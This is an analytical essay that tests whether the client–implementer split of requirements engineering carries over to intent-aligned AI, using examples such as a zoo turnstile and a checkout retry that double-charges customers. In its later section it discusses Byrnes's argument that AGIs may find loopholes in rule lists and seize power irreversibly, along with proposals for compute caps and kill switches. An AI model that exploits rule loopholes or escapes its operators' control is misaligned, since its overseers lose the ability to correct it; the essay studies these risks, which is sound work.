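# Where the requirements-engineering model breaks down for intent-aligned AI

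## What do engineers mean by a requirement, and why compare an AI's instructions to one?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system is for, writing that down, and checking that the result serves the purpose. It became a research field in the 1990s, with its own conferences and journals. By then engineers had known for years that poor requirements were a major cause of late, overpriced and disappointing software, as van Lamsweerde recounts in *From Worlds to Machines*. The field rests on a division of labour between a client, the person or organisation whose wishes the work is meant to serve, and an implementer, who builds something to meet the client's need without having to judge whether the client ought to want it. The client does not have to know how it works.

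Some people who work on AI safety have a similar division in mind when they defend intent alignment, the property that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. People decide what they want and the AI carries it out, so the AI's designers don't have to settle what is worth wanting, a question moral philosophy is unlikely to answer soon. Whether designers can avoid that question depends on how much of the engineers' arrangement still holds when the implementer is an AI, and judging that requires knowing the arrangement in some detail.

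### Requirements are about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave its most careful statement in a series of papers in the 1990s, the best known being "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The environment is the part of the world in which the system will operate and in which people will judge its effects. The machine is the programmed computer that the engineers add to the environment. Zave has summed up the paper's message about the environment by remarking that, for requirements, the environment is the only thing that matters.

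Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement is a condition on that environment that the client wants the machine to bring about. For example, when someone presses the button for a floor, the lift comes to that floor. One can state this requirement without mentioning a computer.

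But a computer cannot lift people itself. It can only switch a motor on or off and read a sensor, and for everything else it depends on how the lift behaves. Jackson lists the relevant facts. With the motor running and its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below it. If the motor stops while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts. So a program that starts the motor, waits for the sensor and then cuts the power will leave the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. The program doesn't need to contain any of these distances, because it relies on the lift behaving this way.

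Zave and Jackson therefore keep apart three kinds of statement, which usually go by their initials:

- **R**, the requirement, is a condition in the world that the client needs the system to bring about or maintain.
- **K**, the domain knowledge, consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does.
- **S**, the specification, describes how the machine must behave at the points where it touches the world.

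R and S express wishes (the optative mood), and K states facts (the indicative). S differs from the other two in that an implementer can build from it directly. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions drawn from the 1997 paper, describes a specification as "directly implementable", and Jackson adds that the implementer needs no further knowledge of the environment.

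The three fit together in one line:

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If a machine behaves as S describes in a world where K is true, one can deduce R without any further facts. Van Lamsweerde calls this deduction a satisfaction argument. Jackson, who writes E where others write K, insists that the link be an entailment. If it were only an implication ("if K and S hold, then R will hold"), it would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check.

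A small example shows the deduction at work. In Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a zoo has bought a coin-operated turnstile and needs software to control it. The zoo wants nobody to get in without paying, so at every moment the number of entries must not exceed the number of coins. The computer cannot detect an entry, and it cannot make anyone insert a coin. It can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about turnstiles close the gap: each visitor must push before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Suppose, then, that S tells the machine to keep the barrier locked unless it has counted more coins than pushes. Provided the lock acts quickly enough, pushes never exceed coins. By the facts about turnstiles, entries never exceed pushes. Hence

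entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

and the zoo has what it asked for.

The client decides on R, a choice Jackson and Zave call "the customer's prerogative". An analyst studies the environment, collects K, writes S and makes the satisfaction argument. The programmer turns S into a working machine and, on Jackson's account, can do so without thinking about either the environment or the requirement. Someone who had never seen a zoo could write the turnstile software correctly from S. Actual projects are much messier, as Zave and Jackson's colleagues in the field readily admit, but this simple division of work makes the comparison with AI attractive.

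### How a correct program can fail

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach their students with the example of a traffic light. The specification, S, is that the light never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement, R, is that crossing traffic does not collide. S alone does not yield R, because a driver could still go through on red. The engineers also have to include in K, their assumptions about the environment, that drivers obey the law and that their cars work. When S and K together do not yield R, according to Godfrey and colleagues, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is mistaken or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the environment.

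Assuming too much is just as bad, and harder to notice. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the driver wants to set off. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so the engineers assume that the driver wants to set off whenever the engine speeds up. Every step of their derivation is valid, but the assumption is false because the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on. On a hot day, the brake may release when the driver has no plan to move.

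*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) takes an aircraft example from Jackson. Reverse thrust must be available when the plane is moving on the runway and at no other time. The software cannot sense a runway, but sensors on the wheels send pulses when the wheels turn. The specification, S, therefore enables reverse thrust if and only if there are pulses, and K includes the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The computer did not register the landing, reverse thrust did not engage, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook lists the failure to engage as one major factor among several. On this account, the software met its specification, but the assumption in K was false.

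Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification, and the product built from it, meet the client's real needs. Easterbrook also counts the check that S and K yield R as verification, because logic can settle it once someone has written all three down precisely. Limiting "verification" to the comparison of product and specification makes it easier to see the boundary between the two checks, which falls where the programmer's responsibility ends. Checking a program against a precise specification can be entirely objective, and software can do much of it automatically. Easterbrook considers validation always subjective, because competent people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the client needs.

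### The checkout that charges twice

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose online checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an AI agent, a system that can read and change the shop's code by itself, to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request is sensible, but the owner needs every order to be charged exactly once. The shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, the money has usually already moved and only the reply has been lost.

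Put in the engineers' terms, beside the turnstile, the case looks like this:

| | Zoo turnstile | Shop checkout |
|---|---|---|
| R | Entries never exceed payments | Every order incurs exactly one charge |
| S | Keep the barrier locked unless coins exceed pushes | After a timeout, send the payment again |
| K | Visitors must push to enter; a locked barrier does not move | A payment that timed out has usually gone through |
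| Do S and K yield R? | Yes | No |

The last column fails because the shop can charge a customer twice for one order. When the customer presses the button, the shop sends a payment request and the payment company takes the money, but its reply gets lost. The shop times out and, following S, sends the request again. The customer is then charged a second time unless the payment company recognises the repeat, and nothing in K implies that it does. Less often, the original request really did fail, so the retry results in a single charge. The owner presumably had this case in mind. For most timeouts, however, S and K lead to the opposite of R, which is worse than leaving R unproved.

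The module would pass verification, because a tester who simulated a lost reply would see it retry. The failure appears only when somebody compares the result with what the shop needs, by reading either the logs beforehand or the complaints afterwards.

This is easy to fix by changing S so that, after a timeout, the module looks up the order in the payment records and sends a new request only if it finds no charge. If the records are complete by the time the module checks them, no order is charged twice. This still doesn't guarantee exactly one charge, since a customer's card may lack funds. Jackson and Zave faced the same problem in their zoo example, where the second requirement was that anyone who had paid could enter. A police cordon might stop a visitor who has paid, so they interpreted the requirement to mean that the machine will not prevent that visitor from entering. The shop could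 also leave the module unchanged and change the environment, by moving to a payment company that ignores a second request for the same order.

The owner's sentence was not a requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense, because it described what the software should do. It was closer to a specification, and a bad one. Easterbrook observes that people who are asked what they need routinely answer with their idea of how the new system should work. Liu and colleagues name the layers differently. The *stated* requirements are those the user puts in the instruction, from a partial and possibly mistaken understanding. The *true* requirements are those the task actually imposes. The *inferred* requirements fall between the two and are the implementer's working estimate of what the task demands.

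The engineers' division of labour also makes it clear that the analyst should have caught the mistake. A programmer who receives "retry after a timeout" as a specification and builds exactly that has done the job. The analyst was responsible for knowing about lost replies, but the shop has no analyst, only an owner and an AI.

### An AI that tries to do what you want

The other half of the comparison comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, a short essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He presents this as narrower than some other definitions then in use. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing but leaves out "the problem of figuring out which thing is right". An aligned AI would also try to figure that out, but like a person it might get the answer wrong.

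Christiano models an aligned AI on a human assistant who is doing their very best for H. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or skill. Teaching the assistant more about H would make them a better assistant without making them more aligned.

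Christiano illustrates the point with an example. A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on which of two readings, distinguished by philosophers, we give the phrase. On the *de dicto* reading, A is aligned because it is aiming at "whatever H wants" and has only guessed wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, A is not aligned because it is not aiming at oranges, the thing H does want. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. He grants that one could defend the *de re* reading, but he likes it less because it brings in many further problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need entirely different techniques.

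The same two readings apply to the checkout. If the AI adds the simple retry because it sincerely believes the owner wants this, it is aligned de dicto, but customers still pay twice. To be aligned de re, it would have to be aiming at one charge per order. So R can fail even when an AI satisfies Christiano's definition, because the AI can have the right motive but a wrong belief about what the owner wants. R can also fail when a program meets its specification, S, but in that case the reason is that S was wrong.

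Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" and says the phrase "what H wants" is even more troublesome than "trying". He considers working out what that phrase means, in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour, to be part of the alignment problem. How much the definition achieves in the meantime is disputed.

### The comparison at its strongest

Requirements engineers have noticed the connection too. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg start from the worry that even a benevolent AI of superhuman ability could do serious harm if its goals do not exactly match ours, or if nobody can specify its objective precisely. This looks like a problem their field already knows. Christiano's essay compares the AI to a human assistant rather than an engineer, but he separates trying to do the right thing from working out which thing is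 right, which is close to the division between implementer and client.

Engineers who design a bridge must get the loads, the steel and the foundations right, but voters, councils and transport ministries decide whether the town on the far bank should have a road. The bridge can be sound even if that decision is foolish. Very few bridges would be built if engineers had to wait until everyone agreed on where roads should go. In the same way, the argument goes, AI designers can work on building faithful implementers and leave to others the question of what is good. They would then avoid value judgements, meaning decisions about what matters or whose interests count that the facts alone do not settle. On this view, they would be right to avoid them, because designers have no special authority on such matters and the people who will use the AI disagree about them anyway.

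Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement for a zoo turnstile is about the turnstile, admitting visitors, the zoo's profits, or the profits of the company that owns the zoo. They also ask whether the developers might recommend free entry, or selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. They answer that the developers must say explicitly which events in the world the requirement concerns (coins, pushes, entries, locks). This fixes the requirement's subject and leaves the ticket price for someone else to decide.

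The strong version also allows engineers to care about consequences. A bridge has to meet safety rules that its client might have preferred to skip, but public authorities set those rules, so one can treat them as requirements from another client. A defender of intent alignment can treat laws and usage policies the same way. The defender can also accept everything in the checkout story. The double charge happened because the implementer didn't read the logs and so didn't find out what the owner needed, not because of any disagreement about what is good.

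That last reply matters because the two halves of the comparison address different problems. Zave and Jackson's framework assumes that the programmer is trying to meet S, and focuses on discovering R and K and linking them to S. Christiano's definition concerns whether the AI is trying, and treats most of the discovery as a matter of knowledge and skill. An AI that takes the engineers' place needs the motive, but someone or something must also do the analyst's work. Four differences between an AI and an ordinary implementer affect whether that can happen without the AI or its designers making the client's decisions.

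Nobody writes a specification for most of what people ask of an AI. The shop owner typed one sentence where an engineer would have wanted several pages, but that difference proves little by itself. The specification mattered because it let the programmer work without knowing R or K and gave the tester something to test against. An argument against the comparison would have to show that an AI working without S must do the analyst's reasoning, and that this reasoning involves choices that belonged to the client.

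How the implementer reads its instructions also matters. Jackson wants the terms of a specification tied to events that everyone can recognise. An AI gets its instructions in ordinary language, and it learns to interpret them through training that its designers set up. Misreadings alone would be an engineering defect like any other. The objection holds only if the designers, in choosing how to train the AI, also decide what counts as serving a client well, for clients they will never meet. They would then be setting some of the goals as well as building the system that pursues them.

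An AI may also receive requirements while it is already acting. A bridge contractor who receives a changed plan can stop work and hold a meeting. The difference matters only if the AI sometimes has to choose between an earlier wish and a later one before the client can, in cases where stopping to wait would also have consequences.

Lastly, the AI may be more capable than the person it works for. This is also true of engineers, whom people hire because they know more than their clients do, and a client who doubts one engineer can pay another to check the drawings. Someone who rejects the comparison because of the AI's greater capability therefore has to show either that validation fails, meaning the client can no longer tell whether the result meets the need, or that the AI's advice has shaped the wishes it then carries out.

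## Do ordinary engineering projects follow the model?

Zave and Jackson's formula relates three kinds of statement but does not specify the order in which people write them down. If human engineers also start work before anyone knows exactly what the client needs, then an AI doing the same shows only that it resembles an engineer. A fair comparison therefore uses engineering as people practise it, including its shortcomings.

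### Building changes the specification

Around 1980, several writers on software recommended finishing the specification before starting implementation. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), Swartout and Balzer replied with two arguments that the two activities have to intertwine.

The available technology may force a change to the specification. An example is a stack, a store from which a program always takes back the most recent item first. As specified, a stack can hold any number of items. A programmer can build it as a linked list, which grows as needed, or as an array, a block of memory that may impose a fixed limit on the stack's depth. Suppose the stack holds the edits that a word processor can undo, and the array has room for a hundred. Somebody must decide what happens when the user makes one more edit. The program could refuse the new edit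 or discard the oldest one. The specification didn't cover this, because there was no limit until the programmer picked an array.

The other argument is that implementation choices suggest additions to the specification. For example, an editor needs a search command, and the programmer already has a pattern-matching routine that will do the job. The routine also accepts wild cards, characters that stand for any text, so a search for "colo*r" finds both the British and the American spelling. Swartout and Balzer point out that this feature may then go into the specification, though nobody asked for it. Most users would probably be pleased, but wild cards would make it harder to search for an actual asterisk.

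In both cases a technical choice has altered S, the specification. Jackson's account allows the programmer to know nothing about R, and such a programmer can't tell whether the altered S still gives the client R. So the programmer has to report the change to someone who speaks for the client. The decision can stay with the client, who can accept the limit of a hundred edits or pay for something better.

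### Faking the rational process

Four years later, Parnas and Clements went further in *A Rational Design Process*. They give seven reasons why engineers will never derive a program from its requirements as a published proof derives a theorem from axioms, though many would like to. The people who commission software don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the developers everything they do know. Many facts emerge only during construction, and some of them invalidate work already done. Even if developers had all the facts, they couldn't keep them all in mind, and outside circumstances change in the meantime. People also make mistakes, cling to design ideas they had before the project started, and reuse software written for other purposes to save money. Parnas and Clements believe that no system has ever been derived from its requirements in this way, and that probably none will be.

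Parnas and Clements advise the team to fake the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced if it had worked in the ideal order. Where a fact is missing, the team notes the gap and carries on, expecting that part to change. When someone finds an error, the team corrects it and updates every later document it affects. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a polished proof instead of the messy work that led to it. Parnas and Clements also want the team to record the alternatives it rejected and why, which the ideal documents would not include.

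Parnas and Clements also say who should write the requirements document. Ideally the users would write it, but they are rarely equipped to, so the developers write a draft and get the users' representatives to review and approve it. One purpose of the document is to stop programmers from making decisions about requirements by accident, but most requirements documents, according to Parnas and Clements, ignore what the system should do when something goes wrong and leave that to the programmer. The lost reply in the shop's checkout is this kind of event, so an ordinary project might well have left it to a programmer too.

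Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, proposed giving up the pretence that a team finishes the requirements before it starts on the architecture (the overall structure of the software). In the model that he and his colleagues call Twin Peaks, the team develops both side by side, in rounds, and adds detail to each every time. His reasons are practical. Clients often recognise what they need only when they see a prototype. Much development consists of choosing among packages already on sale, so what is available shapes what the client asks for. Requirements also change quickly, even before the system goes into use. Nuseibeh makes exceptions for well-defined problems and strict contracts, and thinks Twin Peaks describes much of what the industry already does without admitting it. He is drawing on experience of industrial projects, not a survey. But even in Twin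 Peaks, the team keeps separate descriptions of the problem and the solution.

### What happened on large projects

The best-known field evidence comes from *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, for which Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed staff from 17 large projects. They traced how three problems affected productivity and quality: too few people understood the field in which the software would be used, requirements fluctuated and conflicted, and communication got stuck or broke down. According to Johnson's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page of extracts and comments on the study, the systems were mostly military and usually occupied hundreds of people for five years or more.

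Johnson copies a passage about individuals who had "remarkable control over project direction and outcome". About a third of the projects, so five or six, had such a person, usually a senior system engineer, whom colleagues sometimes credited with saving the system. These engineers stood out because they knew much more about the application than the people around them. Designers also needed scenarios of use, which customers too rarely passed on.

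In Zave and Jackson's terms, a few people held much of K, the domain knowledge, and they were both designing the system and working out what it was for. The textbook model separates those jobs, but these projects seem to have badly needed people who did both. Interviews can only show what staff believed had helped, and military systems of the 1980s are very different from web shops. But the difficulty persisted. *Requirements in the 21st Century* (Hansen, Berente and Lyytinen, 2009), which drew on interviews with more than 30 leading IT professionals, still ranked requirements among the grand challenges of designing large systems.

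Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, asked why some software projects succeed. They had seen two methods work. Some teams wrote a formal specification and checked it with software tools before building. Others built a first version, tested it, and then built again, as happened with the Unix operating system. Either way, the delivered software was a second careful pass at the problem, after a first pass on a machine, where the team could not gloss over the difficult details. Berry and Wing suspect that this second pass matters more than whether the first produced a specification or a prototype. They call their conclusions conjectures, and they deliberately looked only at successes, so their examples don't show how many failed projects also made a second pass. If they are right, a missing specification is less worrying than it looks, provided something else makes the team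 work through the problem again.

### Requirements as an illusion

Some critics doubt that projects always have requirements to specify. Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, reports that at least three projects he observed or took part in produced no meaningful requirements. The teams had labeled many statements as requirements, but these were goals, design decisions, or items from a to-do list or wish list.

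Ralph defines a requirement as a feature that a product must have if it is to achieve a goal. Suppose *n* different designs would achieve goal *g*, and F₁ to Fₙ are their sets of features. The requirements are then the features that all the designs share:

R_g = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

The designs may share nothing, in which case there are no requirements. Or they may share a good deal, but a design nobody has thought of may have none of the shared features. Ralph imagines a company that writes a specification for an elaborate antivirus system. During the review, someone asks why the company doesn't switch to Mac OS or Linux, which have fewer problems with viruses, and the "requirements" turn out to be features of one solution.

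A good part of Ralph's argument seems to depend on his definition of a requirement, though he says it doesn't. His requirements are properties of the product, so they are closer to Zave and Jackson's S. His goals are changes that the product should produce in its environment, which is close to their R. Asking about Linux eliminates the antivirus specification but doesn't change R, which is that malware stays off the company's network. Ralph also concedes that a team doesn't always need to survey every possible design before stating a requirement. It may be enough that a credible informant says the board will never approve a product that doesn't work on an iPhone.

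Clients' lists mix needs with guesses about solutions, and calling both "requirements" gives them the same authority. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) goes further, claiming that most "requirements" are design decisions and that studies of professional designers in many fields show them working from something other than the specification. The shop owner's request for a retry module is an example of a design decision presented as a requirement.

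In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) report two experiments on how the label "requirements" affects the people who design from them. The first experiment had appeared in 2014 with results on originality alone. Its participants were 42 postgraduates at Lancaster University with at least a year's experience of software development. Each had an hour to sketch a health and fitness app on paper from the same 25 items. Half read the items as "requirements" ("The system shall measure calorie intake") and half as "ideas" ("The system might measure calorie intake"). Two judges scored the shuffled, anonymous designs from 1 to 5. The second experiment, with 34 postgraduates in Finland, compared the ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority.

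| Group | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Experiment 1, requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Experiment 2, prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

If the framing had no effect, gaps at least this large would occur by chance at most about one time in fifty. People who read "shall" produced less original but more practical designs, and they rated the list as more important. Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word makes designers fixate on the list and stop questioning it, but their data only partly support this. In *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (2021), three of the same researchers and a co-author accept that such experiments do not establish how the effect arises.

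The participants were students designing a phone app with no client, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to professionals, let alone to people who write aircraft software. The comparison with AI depends only on the finding that human implementers also respond to how a wish is worded, even when its content stays the same.

Mohanani and colleagues also claim, citing other people's research, that users and analysts construct the users' preferences together during the interview. Those preferences may not last. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) similarly argues that requirements in organisations come out of continual political negotiation and are more than a client's needs. So even in ordinary projects, analysts help form the wishes they write down, and the client's prerogative over R is less clear-cut than the zoo example suggests.

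### What the separation is for

Defenders of the separation can concede most of this, because S, K ⊢ R doesn't depend on when the specification is written. A team may write the specification last, or rewrite it every week, and still check at the end whether the specification and the facts together imply that the client's needs are met. On this view, the separation exists so that people can take responsibility for the result.

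That is largely why Parnas and Clements think a rational design process is worth faking. A separate requirements document gives users' representatives something to approve and testers something to test against besides the program. It also lets outsiders review the project, which they call essential to good management. They cite a requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, written years earlier to demonstrate their method. The organisation that tested the software was still using the document extensively to choose tests. This is a single case, and Parnas had helped to write the document, but it shows that a requirements document can remain useful after the start of a project. *How to Fake a Rational Design Process using the SCR Method* (Bharadwaj, 2003) applied the idea to high-assurance software, with tools that help people assess the quality of each document.

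The computer scientist Tony Hoare (1996) describes the same thing from management's side. Managers require the best and most experienced software architects to review every part of a specification, and in doing so the architects take on a share of the responsibility for the project. Even *A Never-Ending Story*, which treats the belief in well-defined steps as the major misunderstanding about requirements, holds that requirements "can and must be engineered".

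A weakness of this reply is that someone who writes the specification after the program can describe whatever the program does and call it intended. The client is then approving a finished product that would be expensive to refuse. The record of rejected alternatives helps, because a reviewer can see what else was possible, but it doesn't make anyone accountable to a client who can no longer refuse the product.

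### Which differences count

A difference between an instructed AI and a human engineer therefore counts against the comparison only if it meets two conditions. It must be a difference from engineering as people practise it, since ordinary projects also depart from the textbook. It must also remove something that made the practice work. Three things may have made it work: a human analyst who understands the client's world, sign-off by someone entitled to refuse, and a check by someone other than the builder. Interviews from the 17 projects support the first, while the case for the other two rests mainly on the judgement of experienced engineers such as Parnas, Clements and Hoare.

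Vague wishes do not distinguish work with an AI from ordinary projects, where Parnas and Clements list them as the first problem. Sensitivity to wording doesn't either, unless an AI is sensitive in some way that people are not. Speed is a real difference, but not necessarily one that matters. An AI may write in a minute what takes a programmer a day, which matters if the client used to spend that day looking at the work and changing their mind.

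The checkout is harder to classify. Clients in ordinary projects also ask for designs and forget about failures. But the shop had no analyst, the owner had no draft to approve, and a tester would have had only one sentence to test against. Many small shops hire a freelance programmer on the same terms, and either the freelancer does the analyst's job or nobody does. The AI's case differs only if the AI does that job worse than the freelancer, or if doing it means making choices that the owner would have expected to make and never sees.

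## What changes when nobody writes a specification?

The programmer of the zoo's turnstile could rely on a specification, S, without thinking about zoos, whereas the AI in the shop had only one sentence from the owner. An obvious response is to write specifications for AI systems too, but researchers disagree sharply about whether anyone could.

### Achiam's proposal and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment in early 2026, has long wanted AI safety to work more like other branches of engineering. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that the wholesale rejection of engineering's safety practices was one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later he complained that almost nobody in the field was willing to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages describing, for many areas of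 use, how an AI should behave and how much error people would accept.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes both posts and cheerfully counts himself among those making the mistake. Before he turned to AI safety, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew into the Sun's corona. He admires how they worked. They knew exactly what a device had to do, and under what temperatures, vibrations and loads. A sensor's specification, for example, might require a reading every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits. They had a model that predicted the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they ran tests and compared the measurements with the model to find out what the model had left out.

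Byrnes then asks what the equivalent would be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a very able person in all areas. Suppose its owner wants to make 250 billion dollars. Jeff Bezos made that much by founding and running a company, so the owner could tell the AI to do the same. But nobody could have given Bezos a specification when he started Amazon in 1994, because nobody yet knew how to run much of its later business, such as renting out computing power over the internet. Byrnes concludes that nobody can say in advance what the AI should be doing at a given moment, and that this is why such an AI would be so valuable.

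Without a specification, S, the owner can still state a requirement, R, for instance that the company should make money without breaking the law. Human founders don't get a specification either, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish the AI from a human in the same job. It suggests that for jobs like this we should compare the AI with a founder instead of an engineer, and few investors would say that a founder simply implements their wishes. To protect themselves, investors read the accounts, sit on the board and can refuse to put in more money. Byrnes expects AGIs to make decisions on a scale and at a speed that people couldn't track, which would weaken all of these protections. If he is right, the loss of oversight weakens the comparison more than the lack of a specification does.

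Ordinary projects revise their specifications as they go. Byrnes doesn't think it would help enough to do the same with AI, correcting the specification each time a slightly more capable system misbehaves. If people feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, they would learn little by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. At some point AGIs will have their first real opportunity to take power irreversibly, and no earlier test will have reproduced that situation.

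For the same reason, he thinks AGI badly needs the engineers' methods, even though he can't see how to apply them. He supposes the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know what that would look like. Christiano's definition of intent alignment is one rough attempt to describe a motive. But a motive can't serve as S, because an implementer told only to try to do what the client wants must find out nearly everything else.

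### The letter and the spirit

A natural objection to Byrnes is that we need to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law, and not how it should run a company. Byrnes answers with a dilemma about how the AI would obey a list of prohibitions.

If a clever AI that is trying to get things done obeys only the letter of a list of rules, it will find loopholes, however long the list is, and the results could be catastrophic. If it obeys the spirit, nobody needs a long list, because "Don't do bad things" would be enough. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys the spirit of either 300 pages of rules or that single line, and Byrnes sees no reason why one should be easier than the other.

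The first half may sound odd to an engineer, since the whole division of labour depends on programmers following S to the letter. Following S works for the turnstile because a satisfaction argument links S to what the zoo wants. A list of prohibitions has no such argument, and it covers only the harms its writers thought of.

A loophole also does more damage if an AI is looking for it, and Byrnes has in mind an AI that treats the prohibitions as obstacles to some other goal. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense would not knowingly use a gap that its operator would want closed, though it might use one by accident, as the retry module did. So the first half of the dilemma is a good reason not to rely on a list of prohibitions in place of the right motive, but a weaker reason not to give a list to an AI that already has that motive.

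Some rules also leave little to interpret. Anton Troynikov, replying to Byrnes, points out that engineers who can't predict how an AI will run a company can still know what physical resources it needs. They could cap its computing power or electricity, or install a switch to cut power to its data centre. Another commenter suggests specifying unwanted outcomes and the conditions under which they can occur. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, the engineers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a condition to prevent. People can check such rules with instruments, so they are much harder to evade by reinterpreting them. However, they only limit how much harm an AI can do and don't help it serve anyone, so the shop's AI could stay within its electricity limit and still charge every customer twice.

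The second half of the dilemma seems right about motives. If an AI doesn't care about the spirit of a rule, more rules won't make it care. But Byrnes's one-line list leaves out a lot of information. A well-meaning new shop assistant can't work out from "Don't do bad things" whether to refund shoes returned after five weeks, but a line in the staff handbook settles it. Christiano's distinction between motive and knowledge applies here too, because a long list can add to what a well-meaning assistant knows.

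The length of the list also affects who makes the decisions. If the list is a single line, the AI, or whoever trained it, has to decide what counts as bad. Each further rule lets its writers make one of those decisions instead. A commenter who proposes the law as a ready-made list concedes that laws leave so much open that societies need courts to apply them. Even a short law is quite long once its court rulings are included, and people with recognised authority wrote those rulings. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to make sure an AI obeys the law either. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a longer document to produce obedience, but it doesn't rule out other uses for the document.

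### What developers already write

Companies that build AI systems do write long documents about behaviour. According to one commenter on Byrnes's post, a large part of safety work on systems like ChatGPT consists of writing "a giant spec" for all sorts of situations, such as when a user asks for a bioweapon, wants medical advice, or asks whether the system is conscious. The document grows as the models become more capable. The commenter broadly agrees with Byrnes about AGI, and mentions the spec to explain why many people find Byrnes's view counterintuitive. They trust current trends more than abstract arguments that the future will be different.

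If the description is accurate, developers are already doing part of what Achiam asked for. They evidently think a long list is worth the effort for present models, although the second half of the dilemma might suggest otherwise. But the description is one person's account in a comment thread, and a document can improve a model's behaviour without making it as dependable as a missile's guidance system has to be.

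Another commenter would settle for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, perhaps a 99.99% success rate for a single run of a model. Byrnes replies that a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track may be 99.99% reliable there and still fail almost every time in cold rain. He is willing to believe that language models can become that reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations, and he notes that after years of work nobody has built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

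His reply doesn't rule out specifying tasks whose conditions people can list in advance, and the shop's checkout may be one. It involves a few events: a request, a charge, a reply and a timeout. A competent analyst could describe in a few pages what should happen after each combination. Nobody did, because the owner didn't know it was necessary.

A developer's behaviour document can't fill that gap, even if it runs to hundreds of pages, because it governs conduct in general. It works like a building code, which applies to every bridge in a country but doesn't give the width of a particular river. The document might include a rule against harmful side effects, but it won't explain how this shop's payment company treats a repeated request. It is also written on behalf of the developer, not the owner, so somebody still has to work out what the owner's task requires.

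### How much users leave out

Records of real work give some idea of how often this happens. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. The developers installed a tool that logs each session and links it to the code they kept. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, with over 229,000 user messages.

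Liu and colleagues, who devised the checkout example, randomly sampled 100 of these sessions, with an average of 17 user messages each. Human annotators first judged whether the user's opening instruction was complete. They labelled it incomplete in 56% of the sessions, because important requirements about the scope of the task, the implementation, the checking or the delivery appeared only in later messages.

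For those sessions, the annotators then picked out the later messages that added or changed a requirement, leaving out those that merely said "yes" or "continue". They judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of these additions before the user mentioned them. Liu and colleagues summarise these as requirements that the agent could have inferred "from the project itself", but the annotators used a looser standard. They counted anything in the session up to that point, including test results and errors. Some of these requirements therefore became inferable only after the agent had done some work or made a mistake.

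With a sample of 100, the true share of incomplete instructions could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. The annotators knew what the user later asked for, and a requirement tends to look more obvious once somebody has stated it. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. The sessions also aren't typical of all work with AI. Baumann and colleagues warn that their contributors are early adopters working on public code, that about 16% of sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and that sessions whose results the user abandoned entirely are probably missing.

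More importantly for the comparison with engineering, nobody made the same count for requests to human programmers. Clients have always left things out, so without that baseline the 56% can't show that they leave out more when they write to an AI. Some of these users may have kept their first message short because they planned to give the details later, as they might with a colleague.

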